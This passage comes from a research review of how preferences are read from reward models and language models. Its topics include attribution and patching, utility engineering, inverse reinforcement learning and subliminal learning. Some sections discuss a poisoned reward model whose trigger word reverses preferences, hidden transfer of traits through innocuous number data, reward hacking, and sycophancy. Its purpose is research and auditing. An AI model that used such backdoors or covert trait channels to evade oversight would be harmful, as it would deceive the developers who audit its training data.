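The software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) takes three techniques for studying language models and adapts them to existing reward models. The techniques rely on how the network builds h, which is the final value of a running total of vectors. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, each of the 32 layers adds two vectors to this total. One comes from an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

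The reward lens multiplies w by the running total after each layer, as though the network stopped there. Nadaf applied it to two models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs from RewardBench. In Skywork, the difference between the preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate scores, it reached that point on average between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the type of pair, and individual pairs varied more. Even when the difference is small at an early layer, the network may already hold the information that distinguishes the responses, in a form that only later layers convert into score.

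Component attribution divides the score among the 64 components by multiplying w by what each one added. Attribution patching, despite the similar name, is a different method that estimates the effect of a change. In both reward models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs about helpfulness, safety and correctness.

Activation patching tests whether a component causally affects the reward model's score. The researcher runs the network on both responses and saves the activations, then runs it again on the preferred response with one component's output replaced by the saved output from the rejected response. A large drop in the score suggests that the preference depended on that component. Patching all 64 components for a single pair takes about 30 minutes, compared with about 10 seconds for component attribution.

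If attribution were a good guide to causes, the two methods would rank the components in a similar order. Nadaf compared the orders by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

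The methods did not agree in either reward model. But each figure comes from a single pair, so the comparison covers three pairs per model rather than the 695 used for the lens. Nadaf acknowledges this and treats the individual figures as rough estimates.

The details also raise doubts about what the patches measured. For the helpfulness pair in Skywork, attribution gave the last MLP the largest contribution, 5.60 points, while patching gave the first MLP the largest effect, 30.31 points. The two responses in a helpfulness pair differ in score by only 6.4 points on average. A patch with almost five times that effect probably disrupted the network's processing, because later layers received the first MLP's output for one response along with the words of the other.

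Nadaf attributes the small effects of patching late MLPs to redundancy, meaning that other components carry the same information and compensate for the replaced one. This cannot fully explain the result for the last MLP, since no component comes after it. The last MLP may add a similar amount to both responses' scores, in which case exchanging its outputs would change little. Attribution for a single response can differ greatly from attribution for the difference between two responses, as it did for practical advice in the carpet example.

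The library can also find a direction for a concept by comparing activations on contrasting texts, then add that direction to the activations to see how the score changes. In Skywork, adding the confidence direction raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, and adding the hedging direction raised it by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, so at least one of these directions probably includes something besides the concept it is named for. Nadaf lists dividing the score among autoencoder features as a future experiment.

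### Estimating feedback from a language model's activations

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) also looked for traces of feedback inside the policy. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* defines "learned feedback patterns" as the changes in a language model's activations that come from training on feedback and help the model do well on that training. It examines how closely these patterns match the feedback.

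In their main experiment, the researchers trained three small language models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4, so the true feedback for each word was known. The researchers then compared activations on sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as the positive feedback implied by "great", and the negative of the distance between those for "awful" and "okay" as the negative feedback implied by "awful". A probe, a simple model that predicts a quantity from activations, learned to estimate these values from autoencoder outputs at the five layers that training had changed most.

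The probes' estimates matched the true ratings poorly. Kendall's tau was 0.042, 0.093 and 0.023 for the three models, and only the second was statistically significant. A tau of 0.093 means the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order. For one model, the probe's estimate for "precious" was −0.81, although the true rating was 2.7. But the probes got the sign right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones.

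Probes that only had to distinguish positive from negative feedback did much better. Marks and colleagues used DPO to train four models on hh-rlhf and, separately, on a dataset that rewards toxic answers. The probes were at least 99.8% accurate in every case. But the researchers' own labels determined whether the values used to train the probes were positive or negative, and almost any language model represents the difference between toxic and harmless text. The baseline for the word ratings was an untrained probe. It would have been more informative to apply the same kind of probe to the models before they received any feedback, since a probe that worked equally well there would be detecting something the models already represented.

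As a further check, the researchers removed features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the film-review task. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. The removal therefore had some effect in two models, but most of the learned behaviour remained.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) directly compares reading features with changing them. The researchers took pairs from hh-rlhf that a reward model ranked correctly and altered them until the ranking reversed. They paraphrased the responses, or added a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. They also used a model that other researchers had poisoned during training, so that a trigger word in the prompt reversed its preferences.

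A classifier then tried to distinguish altered pairs from unaltered ones by their autoencoder features. Separately, the researchers suppressed the features that had risen most in the altered text and counted how often this restored the correct ranking:

| Alteration | Reward model | Classifier accuracy, raw activations | Classifier accuracy, features | Rankings restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Skywork (8 billion parameters) | 50.9% | 94.6% | 29.5% |
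| Added phrases | Skywork (8 billion parameters) | 68.9% | 93.9% | 25.2% |
| Trigger word | Poisoned model (7 billion parameters) | 54.3% | 92.7% | 95.1% |

The features revealed all three alterations, but suppressing them reliably corrected only the reversals caused by the trigger word. In Skywork, suppressing the features for paraphrases and added phrases also reversed 14% to 16% of the rankings on unaltered pairs. The classifier may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style of paraphrasing, and that style may not be what changed the score.

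The features may still have been relevant despite the low figures, because suppressing a fixed set of them by a fixed amount is a crude correction. A correction learned from all the features restored 81.3% of Skywork's rankings for added phrases, but only 20.5% for paraphrases.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes how even a successful patch can mislead, by producing the expected output through parts of the network that normally play no role. Suppose activation a is 1 for lists and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the network uses it. Activation b is always 0 in ordinary text, but any increase in it would raise the score by twice that amount. A researcher who patches the combined direction (1, 1) from a list response into a plain one raises both a and b from 0 to 0.5, and the score goes up by 1. This looks like evidence that the reward model rewards lists,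 although neither activation raises a list's score in normal use. Editing the text avoids this error because it leaves the network unchanged, so a counterfactual pair is a useful check on any feature that seems to affect the score.

The reward models in these experiments have at most about 8 billion parameters, and the policies that Marks and colleagues examined have about 2 billion or fewer. Nadaf expects attribution and patching to disagree more in larger reward models, because these would have more redundant pathways, but has not tested this. The methods in this section also need access to a model's weights, so outside researchers cannot apply them to the private reward models of leading AI companies.

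## Inferring preferences from a trained language model's choices

Anyone who can prompt a language model can ask it to choose between two options, without access to its weights. The model then chooses as an annotator does in a preference dataset, but usually between states of the world instead of responses. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used such choices to argue that large language models have coherent value systems that nobody designed.

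### From forced choices to utilities

The researchers wrote 500 short outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation", and asked each model which of two it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, because a model's answers can vary, and swapped the order of the options. The outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about, so an algorithm chose which to ask about next, favouring outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

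Swapping the order of the options matters because models sometimes favour a letter. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, though it always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model that keeps answering "A" is indifferent between the options, and they count such pairs as a 50% preference for each. Across many models, this made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better.

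They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next. Each outcome has a normal distribution of utilities with mean μ and variance σ², and the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. This gives

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.6, while y has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.4. The means differ by 0.8 and the variances add up to 1, so the model chooses x with probability Φ(0.8), or 79%. If both variances were four times as large, the probability would be Φ(0.4), or 66%. The Bradley–Terry model is similar but does not let some outcomes be more variable than others.

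The main experiments covered 18 open and 5 proprietary models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were intransitive, meaning the model picked x over y, y over z and z over x. Random choices would produce such a cycle in 25% of triples. The utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately as models grew. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

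These results show that a list of numbers can summarise a model's answers to this kind of question, but not that the model tries to bring about the outcomes with high numbers. A program that always picked the longer of two descriptions would also make perfectly transitive choices, and a utility function would fit them, even though the program wasn't trying to bring about any outcome.

Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities carry over from A-or-B questions to free text, although the models are still only describing what they would do.

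### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed results concern how models trade some people's lives against others'. For each group, Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of saving different numbers of people, N, and fitted the curve

U(N) = a·ln N + b.

Two quantities are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). By this method, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and one atheist's life about ten Christians' lives. They also implied that GPT-4o's own well-being was worth more than that of a middle-class American.

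A rate of ten can come from a strong preference between groups or from a weak response to the number of lives. It requires a utility gap of 2.3 between equal numbers of lives when a = 1, but only 0.58 when a = 0.25. If the variances add up to 1, a model with the smaller gap would choose the Japanese lives over an equal number of American ones 72% of the time. This is still a bias, but a much weaker one than "ten for one" suggests.

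### Adding a neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that these findings depended on forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the 11 countries from the exchange-rate analysis. On a four-point scale, where every answer favoured one country, the model ranked some countries above others. When they added a neutral fifth answer, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

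This is compatible with the finding that forced choices are coherent, since a model that declines to choose when allowed can still choose transitively when forced. But it undermines the claim that the exchange rates reveal what Mazeika and colleagues call "deeply ingrained biases". Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they averaged ratings instead of computing exchange rates, so their experiment does not provide a corrected rate.

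The neutral answer may be no more revealing than the forced one. GPT-4o may have learned during training to say that all lives are equal, regardless of its choices, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. Indifference also doesn't fully explain the forced choices, because a model that always answered "A" would come out at 50% for every pair. Varying the numbers would help separate these explanations, because a model that values all lives equally should choose to save eleven people over ten, whichever countries they come from.

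Khan and colleagues also found that format had broader effects across five models. On survey questions about public issues, reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often changed the average answer by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, models compared cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions.

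The effect of a neutral option also depends on which questions include it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared how models rank values in the abstract with the values they favour in concrete scenarios. Adding a neutral option to the abstract questions filtered out weak preferences and brought the two rankings closer together. When the scenarios included one, many models repeatedly answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between the rankings fell to about zero or below.

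### The same choice in different tasks

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their utilities survived changes to the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options and placed long software logs before the questions. The utilities from different versions were highly correlated for GPT-4o and its smaller version. However, large differences, such as the one between a kayak and an asteroid impact, dominate a correlation over such a varied list of outcomes, so it is weak evidence that close comparisons were stable. None of the changes gave the model a different reason for choosing.

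In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the reason they gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, for making each choice. In four versions of the prompt, they told the models to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth version contained only the question. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering.

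With 50 outcomes, the broad order of the utilities stayed the same across tasks, which supports part of the original claim. Rankings of similar outcomes varied considerably, and exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of 10 into about 4 or 25.

In a larger experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked the models to compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. For each model and trait, they then tested whether choices differed between each pair of tasks. Of 300 tests, 111 were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 15. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most significant differences (33 of 60) and the smallest Llama model had the fewest (15 of 60). The more capable models seemed to vary more across tasks, though five models are too few to establish a trend. So the pattern of more capable models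 choosing more consistently may hold only within one format.

Some of this variation may be competent writing. A script for a video blog speaks in the user's voice, so the model may choose the country it expects a vlogger to like. This explanation works less well for questions with factual answers, such as which country has the higher life expectancy, and 31% of the tests on factual traits were also significant.

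*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a model's numerical answers to different types of question about the same items agree, as they should if the model has one underlying utility in dollars. The study rejected the single-utility hypothesis for all six models. The disagreements were often large relative to the price and sometimes reversed which of two offers was better, so researchers cannot freely combine answers to different types of question. The study did not compare numerical answers with A-or-B choices, so those choices might still fit a single utility.

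Comparisons between models can also be unreliable. An earlier study reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers to trolley problems than GPT-4o, choosing more often to sacrifice one person to save several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) attributes the difference to the prompt, which asked for advice ("Should I pull the lever?") and named the dilemmas without describing them. With a reformulated prompt, GPT-4o gave utilitarian answers 99% to 100% of the time, as the reasoning models did. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) used survey answers to place a dozen models on a map of cultural values. In many cases, they could not distinguish a model's position from the noise caused by repeated sampling and changes in wording.

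### From stated choices to behaviour

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show through what they do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the general principles a model endorses with its decisions in detailed scenarios. But deciding what to do in a scenario is different from doing it. Mazeika and colleagues say their method mainly measures stated preferences, because nothing happens to the model or to anyone else when it picks an option.

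In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, work harder for outcomes with high utility. They first repeated the utility measurement for religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% in every case. Forced choices were therefore still coherent in newer models, at least within these four subjects.

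The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. One version promised an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which text was better without seeing what the sponsor had promised. The researchers used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt. These are the shares of comparisons that the first-named version won, without ties:

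| Versions compared | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urging the model to do well against no such urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models did not reliably do better work for outcomes they preferred, although the second row shows that they could and that the judges could recognise the improvement. The last row suggests that the models took account of what their work would fund, because they wrote worse texts for harmful causes. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that models had probably learned to reject in training, so this effect may come from the same training that produces refusals.

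The experiment is good evidence against treating these utilities as general motives, but weaker evidence that the models have no such preferences, because a model might not believe in the sponsor, or might have learned to work equally well whoever benefits, as most developers would want. Zhou and Ackerman also describe an earlier study in which preferences did predict models' donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Utilities may therefore predict choices between options better than they predict effort.

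In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models from ten providers had to carry out the tasks they chose, so each choice affected what the model did next, unlike a hypothetical choice between a kayak and an asteroid. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative. They also favoured requests to explain a concept or fix a problem, and questions that were well written or showed distress. But the models would also choose shorter tedious tasks if they were imitating a person who dislikes tedious work, so this pattern does not show that they would make an effort to avoid such work.

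Shared answers do not guarantee matching behaviour either. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that ten leading models made almost identical decisions in 3,000 everyday dilemmas, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, but it concludes that understanding a value does not straightforwardly lead a model to act on it.

### Inferring a reward from a model's outputs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. A language model's behaviour is the text it writes, so researchers don't need to ask it about its preferences. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested IRL in a case where they knew the reward. They used reinforcement learning to make two small language models (70 million and 410 million parameters) less toxic, then tried to recover the reward from the models' outputs.

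For each prompt, the researchers paired a non-toxic output from the trained model with a toxic one from the original model. They then trained a linear layer on top of the original model to score the non-toxic output higher by a margin, with a heavier penalty for getting the order wrong. This produces a separate reward model that researchers can examine and reuse, unlike the implicit reward, which is computed by comparing the probabilities that two models give to a response.

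The recovered rewards correctly classified 84.2% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models with the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, training with the original reward had reduced the probability of toxic text from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training with the recovered reward reduced it to 6.2%. Neither reward had much effect on the larger model, where the probability fell from 23.7% to 22.2% with the original reward and to 22.3% with the recovered one.

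The method failed when the reinforcement learning itself had gone badly. In one case, the recovered reward classified only 50% of sentences correctly, and training on it raised the smaller model's toxicity to 16.5%. Researchers can easily detect this kind of failure when they know what the reward should be. An auditor without that knowledge might struggle to tell a failed recovery from a model with no clear objective.

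The successes are also less informative than they look. The researchers paired non-toxic outputs with toxic ones, which supplied the difference the method had to learn. A developer who didn't suspect toxicity would not have known to choose those pairs. The recovered rewards also classified sentences slightly more accurately than the original reward did. A faithful copy would have repeated the original's mistakes, so the method seems to have learned to recognise toxicity in general as well as, or instead of, the particular reward.

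Many different rewards fitted the same behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward at 60 points during one training run, and eight good versions classified sentences about equally well but assigned quite different scores. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers consider this a strength because each version could represent a different human preference. But all 60 versions came from one run on a model trained with one reward, so their differences reflect the ambiguity of the data and the training process, not differences between people.

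Later methods deal with this ambiguity more explicitly. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of picking one. A wide distribution means that many different rewards fit the outputs. The method then checks whether its uncertainty estimates are trustworthy and whether the inferred reward is useful for training. *IR³*, whose autoencoder is described above, reconstructs a reward from a trained model's outputs and breaks it into features, so that researchers can look for the ones responsible for reward hacking. With either method, a reward that reproduces a model's outputs may still not be one that the model represents or pursues.

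### Measuring trade-offs with a model of politeness

IRL can produce a reward with thousands of parameters. Cognitive scientists often assume instead that a few named goals explain a choice, and estimate only the weight on each goal. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, applied one such model, originally designed to explain how people balance honesty with kindness.

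In each of their scenarios, someone asks for an opinion of something they made, such as a cake, and the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars. The language model picks one of eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The cognitive model assumes that the probability of each reply u is proportional to exp(α·U(u)), where

U(u) = ω_inf·U_inf(u) + ω_soc·U_soc(u) + ω_pre·U_pre(u).

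U_inf measures how well the reply conveys the true rating. U_soc is the rating the listener is likely to infer, since a higher rating is more pleasant to hear. U_pre measures how well the reply presents the speaker as having a particular balance of honesty and kindness, φ, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. The weights ω describe how much each goal matters, and α describes how consistently the speaker picks the best reply.

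Suppose a cake deserves one star and the only possible replies are "terrible" and "not amazing". A listener who hears "terrible" assigns probability 0.6 to the true rating and expects 1.5 stars. For "not amazing", the figures are 0.3 and 2.3. With no weight on self-presentation, α = 4, and weights of 0.6 on information and 0.4 on kindness, the utilities are 0.6·ln 0.6 + 0.4·1.5 = 0.29 for "terrible" and 0.6·ln 0.3 + 0.4·2.3 = 0.20 for "not amazing", so the speaker says "terrible" 59% of the time. If the two weights are swapped, the speaker says "not amazing" 69% of the time. Fitting the model means estimating the weights from such percentages.

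Murthy and colleagues fitted it to commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini. A small reasoning budget raised φ by 0.23 on average, so models that reasoned first projected more honesty. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the estimates in the expected directions, and by more than similar instructions had shifted people's. In the human data, φ was 0.37 for speakers trying to be kind and only 0.49 for those trying to be informative.

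The instructions affected the fitted weights in sensible ways, and the fitted weights predicted held-out replies better than randomly chosen weights did, with an average squared error of 0.03 compared with 0.06. Random weights are an easy baseline, however. A stronger test would compare the three-goal model with a simpler model, such as one with a single goal, or with a model that uses different goals.

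In eight training runs on two open models, training on UltraFeedback increased the weight on information more than training on hh-rlhf did, while hh-rlhf produced a higher weight on kindness. These differences fit what each dataset was meant to teach, which is some evidence that the weights measure something real. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training.

The claim that the method can diagnose sycophancy has less support. Murthy and colleagues predicted that sycophantic models would give high weight to self-presentation, particularly to appearing kind, and low weight to actually being informative or kind. They found this pattern when they instructed models to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback. They did not test models trained to be sycophantic, but suggest this as a next step.

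The wording of the task also affects what the fitted weights describe. One version asks what a named speaker would be most likely to say, which a language model can answer well by predicting human politeness. Other versions put the model in the speaker's position, but the reported estimates usually average over all versions. The fitted weights may therefore partly describe what models have learned about people, and a good fit by the cognitive model would not rule this out.

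## Why a model's preferences can differ from those read in its training data

Training on preference data changes an existing model, so its preferences afterwards depend on its starting point as well as on the data. Even a correct description of the dataset leaves out that starting point. A model can also learn things from a dataset that a careful reader would not find in it.

### Values inherited from the base model

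*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examines how the pretrained model that a reward model starts from affects its preferences. The researchers had the ten reward models from the earlier exhaustive token search score words as answers to 54 questions, half asking for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists developed to measure two broad concerns. Agency is about achieving one's own goals ("success", "skills"), and communion is about relationships with other people ("love", "friends").

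When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than the Gemma-based ones did. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The reversal matters because a reward model that scored the word "success" highly regardless of the question would have ranked it high both times.

The Llama-based models had more agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens than the Gemma-based models did, but they still had more communion words than agency words. On average, 3.67 of the ten were communion words and 2.33 were agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

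A second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, gave less clear results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference went in the same direction when the question was about the worst thing, so the reward models may differ only in how highly they score those words, whatever the question.

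This comparison doesn't establish that the base models caused the differences. Three of the four Gemma-based reward models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, and several developers trained them in different ways. The researchers therefore examined the base models directly, comparing the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model assigned to 82 of the nouns. They found the same split, even in the versions that had not yet had any instruction or preference training.

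### Comparing two base models word by word

To find the largest differences across the whole shared vocabulary, the researchers treated the gap between the two models as an implicit reward. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the implicit reward is proportional to log q − log p, apart from an offset that depends on the prompt.

The difficulty is that most tokens are absurd answers with tiny probabilities, and the ratio between two tiny probabilities can be enormous. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

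mixture-weighted log-ratio = ½(p + q)(log q − log p).

The following example uses invented probabilities:

| Token | p (Gemma) | q (Llama) | log q − log p | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| "Love" | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.39 | −0.35 |
| Fragment of code | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The weighting lets a token score highly only if at least one of the models is reasonably likely to produce it. Without the weighting, the code fragment would rank far above "Freedom", although neither model would ever give the fragment as an answer. Swapping the two models changes only the sign of each score.

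The researchers tested the measure on a difference they had created. They trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and compared it with the original. When the prompts had the same format as in training, those ten words ranked highest. One of the other weightings they tried did equally well, but they preferred the measure's own weighting for its symmetry.

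On the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score for the real models (0.504). The lowest scores went to the asterisks that begin bold text (−0.506) and to "Love" (−0.386). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

The rest of the list is less consistent. The tokens that Llama favoured include "Friend" and "Har", probably the beginnings of "Friendship" and "Harmony", which both suggest communion. The weighting also has a drawback. Training Gemma on the unweighted implicit reward would in theory turn it into Llama, but training it on the weighted scores would not. The weighted scores rank visible differences but are no longer a reward in the original sense.

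### Identical data, different reward models

The strongest evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which researchers trained reward models from small Gemma and Llama models, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. Some runs used about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection.

In the Skywork run, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed over about the first third of the run, then stopped changing without closing. Both models had moved towards each other, with the Gemma-based model coming to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, and the Llama-based one coming to rank "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. The data therefore had some influence on these rankings, but not enough to erase the difference between the base models.

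The source of the pairs made little difference, but their number did. It took about 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap between Gemma and Llama. Two other comparisons suggest that this figure is not a general rule:

- The researchers trained reward models on a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did. Its gap from Llama did not narrow during the Skywork run and persisted with the largest sample.
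- The two reward models whose favourite answers were "love" and "freedom" in the earlier token search had learned from more than 630,000 pairs, and their gap was still large. Their developer had used a different training objective, with an added term that preserves the base model's ability to write text.

That added term may also preserve the base model's biases, so the second comparison doesn't show that 630,000 pairs would be too few in ordinary training. The researchers acknowledge this, and also point out that their training experiments covered only two dimensions of value, that the reward models they trained were small, and that one-word answers limit the questions they could ask. Other dimensions of value might need more or less data.

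One likely reason for the inheritance is that annotators comparing preference pairs seldom have to choose between something like freedom and something like love. Where the pairs don't vary, the data don't determine the preference, so it comes from the base model, as in the earlier example of formality. The study doesn't test this explanation. Whatever the reason, a method such as WIMHF would produce the same list of preferences for both reward models, because they learned from the same pairs.

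### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A dataset can also teach a model something that its content does not mention. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual design:

1. A language model, the teacher, receives an instruction to love a particular animal, such as cats.
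2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers, which have nothing to do with cats.
3. The researchers discard every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining sequences without ever seeing the instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

When a teacher model is told to love an animal and then writes lists of numbers, a student model trained on those numbers often favours the same animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation based on steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student built on the same network can reproduce those numbers by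 shifting its own activations in a similar way, which also makes it favour cats. When the researchers removed this direction from the student, nearly all of the effect disappeared. When they added the direction to a teacher and trained students on the numbers it wrote, the students named cats about 20 times as often as the original model did.

This explanation suggests that the teacher and student must be closely related. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher learned to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy and then answered 11,000 unrelated requests. A student built on the same Qwen model and trained on those answers reached 59.8% on letter counting in the better of two set-ups, compared with 26.6% for a control student trained on ordinary answers. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%). So subliminal learning can pass on a skill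 as well as a preference, but in this case only to a student with the same base model.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that the two models must begin from the same initial weights. Newer evidence contradicts this. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students under different conditions and counted how many ended up favouring the teacher's animal more than any control student did. These are some of their results for number sequences:

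| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
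| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The last column leaves out every student that failed to beat the controls, so the typical gain between unrelated models is even smaller. Some of the largest gains between different Pythia models also came after training long enough to damage the student's general ability to predict text. Still, some transfer occurred between unrelated models, so shared initial weights are not strictly necessary for it. Among the Pythia models, transfer was much stronger when the student and teacher shared initial weights. Among the OLMo models, students that shared only their initial weights with the teacher did no better than students that shared neither weights nor training text.

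Transfer also depends on the training method and the wording of the test. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. Transfer was strongest when the addition's rank, a measure of its size, was intermediate, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, did find transfer when training all the weights of a Pythia model.

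In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the teacher model had a preference for wolves, and the student model was trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 19.9% when tested with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. Another student, trained with the ChatGPT prompt, mentioned wolves in 95.7% of its answers with that prompt and 0.7% with Qwen's. Someone who tested either student only with the other's prompt could easily have missed most of the effect.

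Researchers also disagree about what in the numbers carries the trait. In earlier work on larger models, shuffling the numbers largely removed the effect, which suggested that their order was essential. Tang and colleagues instead drew numbers at random, matching only how often the biased teacher had begun a sequence with each one. These random sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In some models, then, the signal is largely an excess of certain numbers. A reader could find the excess by counting, but could not tell from the count alone that it is related to dogs or elephants.

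Preference data may be open to the same problem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method called Logit-Linear Selection, which selects examples from existing preference data according to how well they agree with a teacher that has been told to show a trait. According to Tang and colleagues, the study that introduced this method found transfer between different families of models. Its examples were natural text, which can convey more than numbers can. The experiments on subliminal learning use a deliberately biased teacher, so they show that such transfer is possible but not how often it happens by accident. They still give developers a reason to record which models wrote the responses in a dataset and how the pairs were selected.

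### Narrow data that changes behaviour broadly

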